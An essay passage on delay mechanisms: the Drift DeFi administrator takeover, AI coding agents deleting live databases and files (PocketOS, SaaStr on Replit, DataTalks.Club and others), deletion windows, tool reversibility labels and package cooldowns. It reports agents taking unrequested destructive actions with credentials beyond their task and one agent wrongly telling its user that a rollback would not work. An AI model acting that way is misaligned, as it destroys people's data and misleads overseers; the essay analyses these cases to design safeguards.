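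On 1 April the attacker submitted two transactions in quick succession and became the administrator. The attacker then made Drift accept a worthless token as security for loans, inflated the token's price, loosened the withdrawal limits and took real assets against the token. c4lvin estimates the loss at about $285 million, and Drift put it at about $280 million, according to Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026). The Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, counts 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

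It is disputed whether Drift removed a timelock in March or never had one. According to The Machine Herald, TRM Labs said the change of council "eliminated timelock protections", which implies that some existed. Blockaid reports only the new setting. Drift had not published a full account when BlockSec, another security company, wrote its analysis.

Either way, a one-day queue would have given Drift a good chance of stopping the attack. The entry would have shown the administrator's powers moving to an unfamiliar address. Any council member could have recognised that as wrong just by knowing that nobody had planned a handover, whereas finding the bug in Compound's Proposal 62 required a careful reading of new code. Depositors could also have withdrawn their funds. The signed transactions went unused for days, but only the attacker knew what they were for.

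If Drift did have a timelock before, the delay should have applied to removing it. Under OpenZeppelin's rule, a reduction in the delay has to wait in the queue like any other change, so somebody could have objected before the delay was set to zero.

### A fast way to pause

Many projects now have both the delay that Drift needed on changes of administrator and the fast way to stop payments that Compound needed. Changes to the rules go through the timelock, while a small group can pause part or all of the service immediately. Ideally the group has no other powers, so its members can halt lending but can't take the deposits or rewrite the code.

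*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) collects 52 emergency interventions with verified timings. Some went further than a pause, for example by freezing a thief's account. In the table, containment is roughly the share of the money at risk that the intervention saved.

| Who intervened | Cases | Typical time to contain the incident | Average containment |
|---|---|---|---|
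| Holders of a fixed set of keys | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38% |
| An appointed council | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54% |
| A vote | 5 | Days to weeks | 88% |

Votes appear to do best, but Elem and Talmon warn that these five cases mostly involved recovering money after someone else had frozen it. Councils did better than the faster keyholders, which does not fit the argument that speed saves money. However, the two groups may have faced different kinds of attack, and nine cases are too few to settle the question.

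Elem and Talmon express the choice as an expected cost. Simplified to one kind of attack, the cost of an arrangement is

C + p × (T × D + B),

where C is the cost of having the emergency power at all, mainly in lost trust, p is the chance of an attack, T is the time taken to stop it, D is the loss per hour and B is the disruption that the intervention causes.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a service has a 5% chance of an attack each year and would lose $2 million an hour during one. If stopping the attack takes a seven-day vote, the service loses $336 million, or $16.8 million a year on average. If the service can be paused after half an hour, it loses $1 million, or $50,000 a year on average. The pause is worthwhile unless the distrust and disruption it causes cost more than about $16.75 million a year. The formula exaggerates the benefit for small services, since one that holds $50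 million can't lose $336 million. Elem and Talmon also acknowledge that distrust is hard to quantify.

A pause is little help against an attack as fast as the one on Drift. The thief took about $24 million a minute, and a group that needed half an hour to act would have done so 18 minutes after the last withdrawal. Only a delay before the change of administrator could have given people enough time to respond.

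Critics usually object that the fast path concentrates power in a project that promised to have no one in charge. At Venus, the developers cancelled a proposal that had won a majority. The voters may have been bribed, but the developers could use the same power to cancel an honest decision they disliked. The keys are also a target, because anyone who steals them can shut the service down.

Some projects make the power to pause contracts expire. Balancer, an exchange, let its team pause certain pools of deposits only for a fixed period after their creation. When attackers exploited a flaw in November 2025, the team paused the newer pools and contained the loss there. In older pools the period had ended, so nobody could stop the theft, a weakness that retention locks share.

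A pause can also undermine the timelock, because the wait is meant to give depositors time to leave, and they can't leave if the pause freezes withdrawals. Someone who controlled both the administrator's powers and the pause could queue a hostile change, freeze everyone's money and wait two days. Curve, another exchange, has an emergency council that can't freeze deposits or withdrawals. This lets customers leave, but it also lets thieves withdraw money, as they did at Drift.

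## 2025 and 2026: AI agents that delete production data

Drift lost its money because nothing delayed a change of administrator. Three weeks later, with no attacker involved, a small software company called PocketOS lost its live database because a deletion also took effect without delay.

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a credential mismatch and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk that holds a database, at the hosting company Railway.

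To do this, the agent needed an API token, a secret string that lets a program act on an account. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but Railway accepted it for any operation. The agent used it to send one request, which deleted the live database within nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted an instruction not to run destructive commands in git, a tool for managing code, unless the user asked for them. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the service receiving the request has to enforce the limits.

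### A window on the website only

If someone at PocketOS had deleted the volume through Railway's website, Railway would have held the deletion for 48 hours and emailed a link to undo it. The API carried out the same deletion immediately. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains on Railway's behalf that customers' scripts had always relied on the API to do whatever an authenticated caller asked.

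Railway had designed its waiting periods for people who click on the wrong thing. Its *Project Deletion Grace Period, Railpack Improvements* (2025) introduced a waiting period for whole projects with the example of a user who deletes a project while tidying a workspace and realises too late that it was the wrong one.

On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* deleting the wrong one of two volumes through the same API call. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the website and that the API deleted volumes permanently.

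That thread doesn't mention an agent, and the customer on 13 April, who made the same mistake, was apparently a person. When Railway fixed the problem, its *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026) explained the danger by contrasting people with agents: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." Both cases, however, involved an API call that nobody could undo.

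### Ten minutes to notice, two days to recover

Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes of the deletion. With a 48-hour window, he would still have had more than 47 hours to click the link.

Instead, he had to look for backups. Railway kept a volume's backups in the volume itself, and its documentation warned that wiping the volume deleted them too. The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

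On Sunday, Crane announced that the data was back. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway needed only 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in touch. The recovery was apparently complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for events such as hardware failure. Abdelwahab says the API call had made the customer's own backups "look unavailable". That may understate what happened to them, since one of Railway's fixes was to delay the deletion of backups as well. Neither Abdelwahab nor Cooper says which copy Railway used.

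Crane noticed the deletion and recognised it as a mistake within minutes, but only Railway could cancel it. It took two days to reach someone there who would.

Within a week, Railway changed the API so that deleting a volume through it now starts the same 48-hour window as deleting one on the website. Its other measures would have protected PocketOS less. Abdelwahab says customers can limit a token to one project or one environment, though he admits that Railway hadn't made the choice obvious. But a token for managing live web domains presumably needs access to the live environment. Crane wanted limits by operation, so that a token for domains couldn't delete volumes. Railway also promoted its Guardrails feature, but its two policies at the time restricted public web addresses and network connections, not deletions.

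### Other deletions

In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a service for building software with AI, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin's company SaaStr during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* dates the incident to 18 July. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but he recovered the data manually. The Stack reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and a one-click restore.

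Replit responded mainly by keeping the agent away from live data. According to Replit, agent sessions now connect to a development database, and the published app uses a separate one. SaaStr adds that the agent must now have access to Replit's internal documentation so it can suggest a rollback when one is available.

The course provider DataTalks.Club lost its database in February 2026 even though its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was watching. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published under the name alexeyondata, he writes that he had moved to a new computer without copying the state file, in which Terraform records the cloud resources it manages. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to this small setup mistake. Without the file, Terraform treated the live system as missing and started building a duplicate.

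Grigorev stopped it, told the agent (Anthropic's Claude Code) to remove the duplicates, and fetched the old state file. He didn't notice that the agent had started using that file. The agent then said it would run Terraform's "destroy" command because that would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it go ahead. The command destroyed the live platform, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic snapshots of the database.

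Soon afterwards he found the course website down. He paid for faster support, and AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. AWS restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion.

In early 2026 Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Claude Cowork to organise files on his wife's computer. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, reports that the agent deleted 15 years of family photos with a typed command. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the number at over 15,000 and notes that the command bypassed the Trash folder. As at Railway, the computer gave a second chance to people who clicked but not to programs. Apple support told Davidov how to recover the photos from iCloud, its online storage service. Apple normally keeps deleted iCloud files for 30 days, according to its *Recover deleted files on iCloud.com*, so he probably had a deadline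 he didn't know about.

*Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) reports that in July a developer found every table in a live database empty ten minutes into a session with an agent. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) appears to describe the same case. The model, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken the live system for a test one, and backups saved only part of the data.

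In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* says that the agent had access to the production server and that the season couldn't air.

| Case | What the agent deleted | Did a window apply? | Who noticed, and when | Recovery |
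|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaaStr on Replit, July 2025 | A live database | No | Unclear | Lemkin restored it manually |
| Davidov's photos, early 2026 | 15 years of family photos | Not the Trash; probably iCloud's 30 days | The agent reported it | iCloud, after a call to Apple |
| DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | The live platform and its snapshots | No | The founder, soon after the command finished | AWS restored a hidden snapshot after 24 hours |
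| PocketOS, April 2026 | A live database, and apparently its backups | No, only on the website | The founder, within ten minutes | Railway restored it after about two days |
| Supabase database, July 2026 | Every table's contents | None reported | The developer, during the session | Backups, in part |
| Swedish reality show, October 2026 | The final cut of a season | None reported | Unclear | None reported |

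In the first four cases, the data came back from a copy that the owner couldn't see, didn't know about or had heard was useless. These copies worked like deletion windows of unknown length, and the owners could use them only by persisting or reaching the right person. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost his database for good. With a declared window, the owner knows that it exists and when it closes.

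People probably take longer to notice deletions than the table suggests. Losing a live booking system causes complaints within minutes, and a company's founder can get press coverage. If an agent deletes an archive that nobody opens until the annual audit, the loss may never be reported, or may be reported without anyone connecting it to the agent.

### Delay instead of a question

Crane proposed requiring a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message or email. Typing "DELETE" wouldn't meet that standard. Some tools even include the override option in the error message when they block a risky command. Madden, who writes for the database-software company Prisma, quotes examples such as "--accept-data-loss". In one case he cites, an agent asked to change a single field dropped 87 tables. Prisma is selling a new version without these options, but Madden's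 criticism is more credible because some of the worst examples come from Prisma's own older software.

A text message asking a person to approve the deletion would have stopped the PocketOS agent. But each such request holds up the work until someone answers, whatever the hour. Suppose a company's agents make 200 deletions a month and two are wrong. Someone would have to answer all 200 requests, whereas a pending-deletion window would only require them to cancel the two wrong deletions. People asked that often are likely to start approving automatically, as many experienced users of Anthropic's coding tool already do.

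The person also has better information later. Before a deletion, an approver has to predict what will break. If the provider disables the resource at the start of the window, whatever depends on it breaks while the data still exists. At DataTalks.Club, the agent had stated its plan and Grigorev had accepted it, so he would probably have approved a formal request too. He discovered the problem within minutes because the website was down.

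When an agent deletes data quickly, watching it and interrupting it is no substitute for a delay. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds, or about 466 a second. A user who stopped it halfway would still have lost 24,000 files.

A delay is also easier to add to an existing API than a confirmation prompt is. A script that runs at night can't answer a new prompt and would fail, but it can send the same deletion request as before, and the provider can carry it out two days later. Scripts that need the resource deleted immediately are the exception.

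Requiring approval is safer than a pending-deletion window when nobody responds, because the database is kept unless someone approves the deletion, whereas a window deletes it unless someone intervenes. Waking somebody up for approval is worthwhile when a deletion is rare and could end a business. For most deletions, which are routine, a window takes much less human effort, but it protects the data only if it applies to the deletion and somebody notices in time.

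### Where the delay can fail

An agent may have permission to skip the wait. When a customer deletes a cluster (a group of database servers), the database company ScyllaDB now keeps the backups for a day by default. Whoever makes the request can choose any period up to 60 days, or zero, which deletes the backups at once. An agent asked to cut storage costs has a reason to choose zero. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a 30-day trash that covers its website, API and command line, but users can empty it immediately. The settings that skip the wait for encryption keys create the same risk.

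An agent can also destroy data without triggering the window. Railway's 48 hours begin when someone deletes a volume. If an agent logs in to the database and drops every table, the volume remains, so the window never starts and the customer needs a backup. The Supabase deletion and the 87 dropped tables both happened this way. Extending the window to every volume deletion therefore doesn't protect against a common way of deleting data. It may be the most common way for coding agents, since changing tables is an ordinary part of their work.

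A delay doesn't deter an AI agent the way it deters a robber, because the agent can request a deletion, report that the task is finished and end the session. It won't return the next day to reconsider the request unless someone has programmed it to.

An agent may recognise its mistake sooner, though. Abdelwahab argues that agents tend to carry on after a mistake and make it worse, but Davidov's agent wrote that it needed to "stop and be honest", and the model in the July case also reported destroying the database. An agent that recognises its error within a minute could cancel the deletion itself if the API let it. Providers could grant permission to cancel widely, since the dangerous permission is the one to skip the wait.

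If the agent doesn't notice, the task's owner has to, but the owner may have moved on to something else. Railway relies on an email to tell the owner. In August 2026 the Railway customer meirelon tried to delete an old volume that no longer belonged to any service (*Detached volumes can't be deleted*). The API reported success, but the volume still appeared in the list. Meirelon concluded that the deletion had failed and tried other ways, including attaching the volume to a new service and deleting that service.

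Railway's automated support replied that the first request had worked. The volume was in its 48-hour window, and Railway had emailed a link to restore it. The customer had been studying the volume closely but didn't know that a countdown was running. The website didn't show detached volumes, so the customer couldn't see or cancel the deletion there. If the email had gone to an agent's own account, no one might have read it.

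The customer suggested that the API should reply "queued for deletion — retained for 48h". This would be a small change for Railway, and both the agent and the person reading its report would know that the data had not yet been deleted.

### Replies that include a deadline

Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a general version of this reply in *NaSh*, their design for a command line that accepts instructions in ordinary language. They expect its users to notice mistakes later than people who type commands themselves, because its users are further from the details. For example, if an agent writes files to a distant folder, the user may not find out for a long time.

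For calls to outside services, they propose that each operation should have a matching "undo" operation wherever possible. The service would answer every request with an undo context, which contains the information needed to reverse the request and any limits on doing so, such as a deadline. If one service calls others to do the work, it combines their contexts, for instance by reporting the earliest deadline:

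D = min(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ),

where each d is the deadline of one of the services involved.

For a Google Cloud project with stored files, the combined deadline would be seven days, not 30. The team that restored its project too late to save its pictures would have known from the start that it had only seven days.

Gyawali and colleagues present undo contexts as an idea for future research. Every provider would have to write and maintain the undo operations, and some actions cannot be undone. The context also would not help if the agent received it but never passed it on.

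*CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system for stopping several agents from interfering with one another. Each tool registers a way to reverse a change before making it. When one agent changes something that another has relied on, the system notifies the second agent, which decides whether the change matters. With an inexpensive model, agents misjudged this in only 5% of trials. That is encouraging for using an agent as a watcher, although judging whether another agent's deletion was a mistake may be harder.

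### What tool labels leave out

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that describes each available tool to the agent. A tool's description can label it as read-only, as destructive or as affecting the outside world. The labels don't specify which operation would reverse an action, who has authority to reverse it, what that would cost or how long it remains possible. An agent can therefore learn from them that a tool is destructive, but not, for example, that its action can be reversed within 48 hours.

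Glama's directory entry for *volume_delete*, a tool that deletes Railway volumes, lists no labels. According to Glama's review, the tool's description also omits whether the deletion is irreversible.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 17 November 2026) proposes a five-class scale and applies it to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
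| R0 | No outside effect | Act alone | 333 |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | A further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a known cost | Ask, or use an agreed budget | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act alone | 115 |

More than half of the 203 tools that change something are in R4. This is compatible with Anthropic's estimate that only 0.8% of agents' actions appear irreversible, because the estimate is based on how often agents used tools, while the registry count covers all the tools available.

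By these definitions, Railway's API call for deleting a volume was in R4 until April 2026. It would now probably be in R3 for the first 48 hours and in R4 after that, because the agent needs a person to open the email during those 48 hours. The class therefore depends on the time and on who holds the link. The registry has an optional field for undo windows, but someone has to keep it up to date, and Railway changed its rule within days.

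Waghmare and Sufi compared their classes with the existing labels for 481 tools, after converting the labels to the same scale. The classes and labels differed for 118 tools, about a quarter. For 20 of these, an agent following the labels would have gone ahead without the approval the registry required, and for another 41 it would have needed approval that the registry did not require.

These figures measure disagreement with the registry, which may itself be wrong. Waghmare and Sufi drafted it with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. Sufi's ratings matched the registry's for only 75 of the 148 tools and were higher for 67. The registry's rules passed all 738 automated checks, but the expected answers came from those same rules. The scale looks useful as a vocabulary, but letting an agent act on the individual ratings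 would be risky.

The paper's most useful experiments test what happens when someone undoes a change after others have carried on working. In one, an agent edited a file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. In all four tests, restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's edit along with the agent's. Merging the versions kept the colleague's edit, but this method left the file unchanged when both had edited the same line. In a database, deleting a table that the agent had added also deleted a row that someone had since put in it.

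PocketOS presumably had this problem too, since its customers worked from the three-month-old backup until Railway recovered the newer data, and somebody then had to combine two sets of bookings. Disabling a resource during the window avoids part of the problem, because nobody can add to it before the owner cancels the deletion.

### A missing measurement

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to count how often a safeguard based on their classes would have required approval. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, it would have required approval 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. No one responded to these approval requests, so the replay doesn't measure how many bad actions people would have refused.

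None of the three research projects measured how often people cancel an agent's pending action in time. Railway's posts about its window don't give a figure, although the company could presumably count how many queued deletions its customers restore and after how many hours. That count would leave out mistakes nobody noticed. To include them, researchers could have agents mix deliberately wrong deletion requests with legitimate ones, much as Gould and colleagues planted swapped digits. They could then count how many of the wrong requests the owners cancel before the window closes.

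## How long a window must be to catch an agent's mistake

Cloud companies have set deletion windows of 48 hours, 7 days, 30 days and 90 days, mostly without publishing measurements of how long customers take to notice a mistake. Better figures exist for the delay that many programmers now impose before installing new versions of other people's code.

Most software depends on packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. If an attacker steals a package maintainer's login and publishes a malicious version, automatic update tools can install it within minutes. Many of these versions copy passwords and keys from the machine, and uninstalling the package doesn't undo the theft. Programmers can set a cooldown, a wait of a few days before installing any new version, to give the registry time to remove malicious ones.

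### Three days or seven

William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in November 2025 by looking at how long ten attackers had before somebody stopped them. Eight had less than a week, according to Nesbitt's *Package managers need to cool down* (2026). A 14-day wait would have stopped all but one of the attacks. *On dependency cooldowns* (2025), a critical reply, quotes Woodruff's warning that the sample was "very small".

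A larger collection of cases suggests that a shorter wait is enough. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) reconstructed 12 incidents in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown. The other 40 were all removed within 2.5 days, so a three-day wait would have worked as well as a seven-day one.

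The result depends heavily on which attacks are in the sample. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense* lists 21 well-known incidents and estimates that a seven-day wait would have blocked 11, shortened the exposure in two and had no effect on eight. Those eight include a backdoor whose author spent two years gaining trust within the XZ Utils project, and Log4Shell, an accidental bug. In one of the 11, a malicious package aimed at PyTorch users stayed up for about five days, so a three-day wait would have let it through. All three collections also leave out undiscovered malicious code, which makes waiting look somewhat more effective than it is.

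Since July 2026, GitHub's Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates to a project's packages, has by default waited three days after a new release before proposing it, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). Updates that fix known security holes are exempt. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* explains that three days gets users past most attacks that spread through new releases without holding updates back longer than necessary.

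Before that default, users had mostly chosen a week. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had turned on Dependabot's wait by the end of April 2026, and that none had dropped it entirely. Of the general delays they set, 64.3% were seven days. Users may have chosen that length without much thought about the evidence. Warnings from automatic checking tools prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions made purely for security, and one such tool, zizmor, by default flags any wait shorter than seven days.

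Package managers, which download and install software packages, added similar settings quickly. The JavaScript tools pnpm and Yarn did so in September 2025, Bun in October and npm in February 2026. Python's uv accepted waits such as "1 week" from December 2025, and pip followed in 2026. Ruby's Bundler added an optional wait in June, as Shibata (2026) announced in *Cool down before you install*. In October, Gooding (2026) reported in *Rust 1.100 Will Add Dependency Cooldowns to Cargo* that Rust's package manager would get one too.

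The settings are easy to get wrong. Both pnpm and Bun call theirs "minimumReleaseAge", but pnpm counts in minutes and Bun in seconds. A programmer or an agent who copies pnpm's figure for a week, 10,080, into Bun's settings gets a wait of 2.8 hours, shorter than the median malicious release survived. Since version 11, pnpm has waited one day by default, but it installs a younger version if no older one fits. In May 2026 a contributor to the software project Nx installed a malicious package that was 77 minutes old, although the project had set a seven-day wait. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that the project used an old version of pnpm that didn't recognise the setting.

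Waiting also delays a lot of harmless software. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company-wide gate that refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days. The ones Jurković looked at were all normal releases.

### If everybody waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait before installing a new version rely on others to install the malicious one, get hacked and raise the alarm. If everyone waited a week, the attack might just be discovered a week later.

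The usual reply is that scanners can find malware before anyone installs it. In a test described in *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a scanner examined 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and averaged about 2.5 malicious packages found and two false alarms a day. PyPI also lets a group of trusted reporters trigger a quarantine automatically, which stopped an attack on the telnyx package in 2026.

This answers much of the objection, but perhaps not for the attacks that worry people most. PyPI says most of its malware arrives in brand-new packages, but the telnyx attacker added malware to a package already in wide use. In a similar attack on the package LiteLLM, people and programs downloaded the malicious versions more than 119,000 times. Thirteen users sent reports, and some of them may well have been victims.

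The free-rider essay proposes that registries themselves hold every new release for a few days, scan it, and notify its maintainers that it is waiting. Maintainers who hadn't published anything would know immediately that something was wrong. A central queue would also protect people who had never heard of cooldowns. Debian, a version of Linux, already makes packages wait 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing edition.

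Neither arrangement stops an attacker who can wait longer than the delay. *On dependency cooldowns* also points out that an attacker could report a security hole in the old version of a package, so that users rush to install the malicious new one as a fix.

A provider can't simply copy GitHub's three days for an agent's deletions. Many strangers and several scanners examine a popular package, but a deleted archive may matter to only one company, and perhaps to one person there.

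### The chance of a catch

To choose a window for deletions, we need to separate whether anybody would catch the mistake from how long it would take them. Define:

- *W*, the length of the window;
- *N*, the time from the request until someone notices it and recognises the mistake;
- *R*, the response time from then until someone cancels;
- *q*, the chance that someone would notice, recognise the mistake and be able to cancel if there were no deadline.

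The deletion gets caught only if such a person exists and is quick enough, so

P(catch) = q × P(N + R < W),

where the second probability covers only the mistakes that someone would eventually catch. The formula assumes that the window applies to the request and that cancelling restores everything, the other two of the five conditions for a catch. If either is uncertain, its probability multiplies the result too.

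Lengthening the window raises only the second factor, so if *q* is close to zero, even a window of a year would hardly help.

The LiteLLM attack shows why the formula should include response time. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes later. The code editor VS Code now waits two hours before it updates extensions automatically. A two-hour wait on LiteLLM would have ended after the first report but half an hour before the quarantine. PyPI (2025) handled 66% of that year's malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, so a one-day wait would sometimes end before PyPI responded, even if all malware were reported instantly.

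### Waiting for the next use

Suppose a provider disables a resource as soon as an agent asks to delete it, and the next person or program to use it gets an error, recognises the mistake and cancels the deletion at once. Then *q* is 1 and *R* is 0. If the resource is normally used every *U* days and the agent makes its request at a random moment, the next use is equally likely to fall at any point in the following *U* days. The chance of catching the mistake is then *W*/*U*, up to a maximum of 1.

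| Window | Needed every 30 days | Needed every 91 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| 7 days | 23% | 7.7% |
| 30 days | 100% | 33% |
| 90 days | 100% | 99% |

A 48-hour window, like the one Railway introduced after the PocketOS deletion, is long enough for a live database, because customers notice within minutes that the database is gone. For data used in a monthly payroll run, the same window would expire before anyone noticed 14 out of 15 mistaken deletions.

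Response time matters most for short windows. If it takes a day to find someone with the right login, the chance of catching a mistake falls to (W − 1)/U. For the payroll data, a two-day window then catches 3.3% of mistakes, half as many as before, while a 30-day window still catches 97%.

These figures assume that the whole resource disappears at once. Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter in a book on running large services, reports that people quickly notice a suddenly empty database but may need days to notice a gradual loss. In a study of 19 data recoveries at Google, the hardest cases involved low-grade corruption or deletion discovered weeks or months after the faulty software was released.

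Suppose an agent writes a clean-up program that wrongly deletes ten customer records a minute, and each record stays recoverable for seven days. If no one notices for three weeks, the program will have deleted 302,400 records. The 201,600 deleted in the first two weeks can no longer be recovered, even though each was kept for the full seven days.

### Reading the list

The company could also have someone review the pending deletions. If its agents make 400 deletions a week, 1% of them wrong, and each deletion takes two minutes to review, checking them all takes 800 minutes, or about 13.3 hours, a week.

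That is a third of somebody's job, so the company might check a random 10% instead. The reviewer then spends 80 minutes a week on 40 deletions. If the agent makes four mistakes a week, the sample includes 0.4 of a mistake on average. A reviewer who recognises 80% of the mistakes they look at catches 0.32 a week, or about one every three weeks. The other 3.68 go through unless somebody notices them another way.

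All these inputs are assumptions, and some may be optimistic. The students in Gould and colleagues' experiment missed about a third of the planted errors even after a six-second pause. An error rate of 1% may also be too low. For *DELF* (Cohn-Gordon, Damaskinos and colleagues, 2020), an expert checked 334 rules that Facebook's developers had written about whether deleting one thing should also delete another. Eight (2.4%) were wrong, and three of those wrongly marked linked data for deletion. The developers were professionals whose colleagues also reviewed their work, though their error rate may not carry over to agents deleting databases.

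A longer window doesn't help the reviewer much. With 30 days instead of seven, the list holds more deletions at any moment, but 400 new ones still arrive each week and the reviewer still has 80 minutes. The extra time helps mainly after a holiday or an unusually busy week.

Choosing what to review helps more. Suppose 40 of the 400 deletions involve data that someone used in the past three months, and three of the four mistakes are among them. A reviewer who reads only those 40 catches 2.4 mistakes a week in the same 80 minutes.

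The PyPI scanner did this kind of sorting on a much larger scale. It examined nearly 2,500 packages a day, which would take people about 83 hours at two minutes each, and left four or five alerts for them to check. Mistaken deletions are probably harder to pick out, because malware often has recognisable features, such as code that collects passwords, whereas a command to delete the wrong archive looks the same as a correct one.

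Cohn-Gordon and colleagues provide some evidence that people catch mistakes of this kind in practice. Their system makes deletions temporarily reversible, and Facebook used it to recover wrongly deleted user data in tens of incidents. That count doesn't show what share of mistakes people caught, but it is better evidence than we have for most deletion windows.

### Friday afternoon

If an agent requests a deletion at 5 p.m. on Friday, a 48-hour window closes at 5 p.m. on Sunday. In a company that works from nine to five on weekdays, nobody is at work during that window.

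A 48-hour window that opens between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Saturday falls entirely within the weekend. Those 16 hours make up 9.5% of the week, so if an agent runs day and night and its requests arrive evenly, almost one in ten windows will include no working hours. A three-day window always includes at least eight working hours in an ordinary week, because the usual weekend gap is 64 hours. A Monday holiday stretches that gap to 88 hours, long enough to contain a three-day window, and a ten-day closure at New Year can contain an entire seven-day window.

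A provider could count only the hours when someone is on duty. A window of 16 working hours would then give the customer two full working days. For a request made at five on Friday, the window would end at five on Tuesday, and for one made at five on Monday, it would end at five on Wednesday.

The provider would need each customer's working hours and holidays, and an agent that could edit them could mark Sunday as a working day. A cruder rule would avoid most of these problems by moving a deadline to the end of the next working day if it falls when the office is closed. The Friday request would then expire at five on Monday, giving someone eight working hours to see it.

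Time zone differences can also leave people with less time than they expect. Nesbitt notes that a few hours' difference between a server and a laptop can decide whether a package is old enough to install. A deletion deadline of 00:00 on Tuesday in UTC, the standard time that most servers use, falls at 4 p.m. on Monday in California in winter. An engineer there who reads "Tuesday" and waits until that morning to stop the deletion is too late. The warning should give the deadline in the reader's local time.

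Reminders are less burdensome than a longer window and may catch more mistakes. If each email has an even chance of reaching someone who will act on it, sending three instead of one raises the chance of a response from 50% to 87.5%, provided their chances are independent, which they often aren't. Three emails to an engineer who has left the company are no better than one, so the second should go to someone else. The last has to arrive early enough for someone to respond, which means Friday morning for a Sunday deadline.

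But at 400 deletions a week, three emails for each would add up to 1,200 emails. People would be more likely to read a single list each morning of the deletions about to become permanent, with recently used resources at the top.

### The price of another day

Each extra day of waiting applies to every deletion, including the correct ones, but pays off only for the wrong ones. Let *p* be the chance that a deletion is wrong, *L* the loss if nobody catches it, and *c* the cost of keeping one deleted resource for another day. For a resource that someone needs every *U* days, the extra day is worthwhile as long as

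p × q × L / U > c,

until the window reaches *U* days. After that, the extra days add nothing, because the next use has already come and gone. (This again ignores response time.)

Suppose *p* is 1%, *q* is 80% and the loss would be $20,000. If someone needs the data every 91 days, each extra day is worth about $1.76, so a company that pays $1 a day for storage should keep the data for the whole quarter. If someone needs it every 30 days, each extra day is worth $5.33 up to the thirtieth day and nothing after that. The least-used data should therefore often have the longest windows, though an agent asked to cut costs is likely to suggest the opposite.

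Besides requiring more storage, a longer window can delay security fixes along with everything else, as Compound's users found when a repair took nine days. People who find a wait too long also look for ways to skip it, which can cancel out the benefit of lengthening it.

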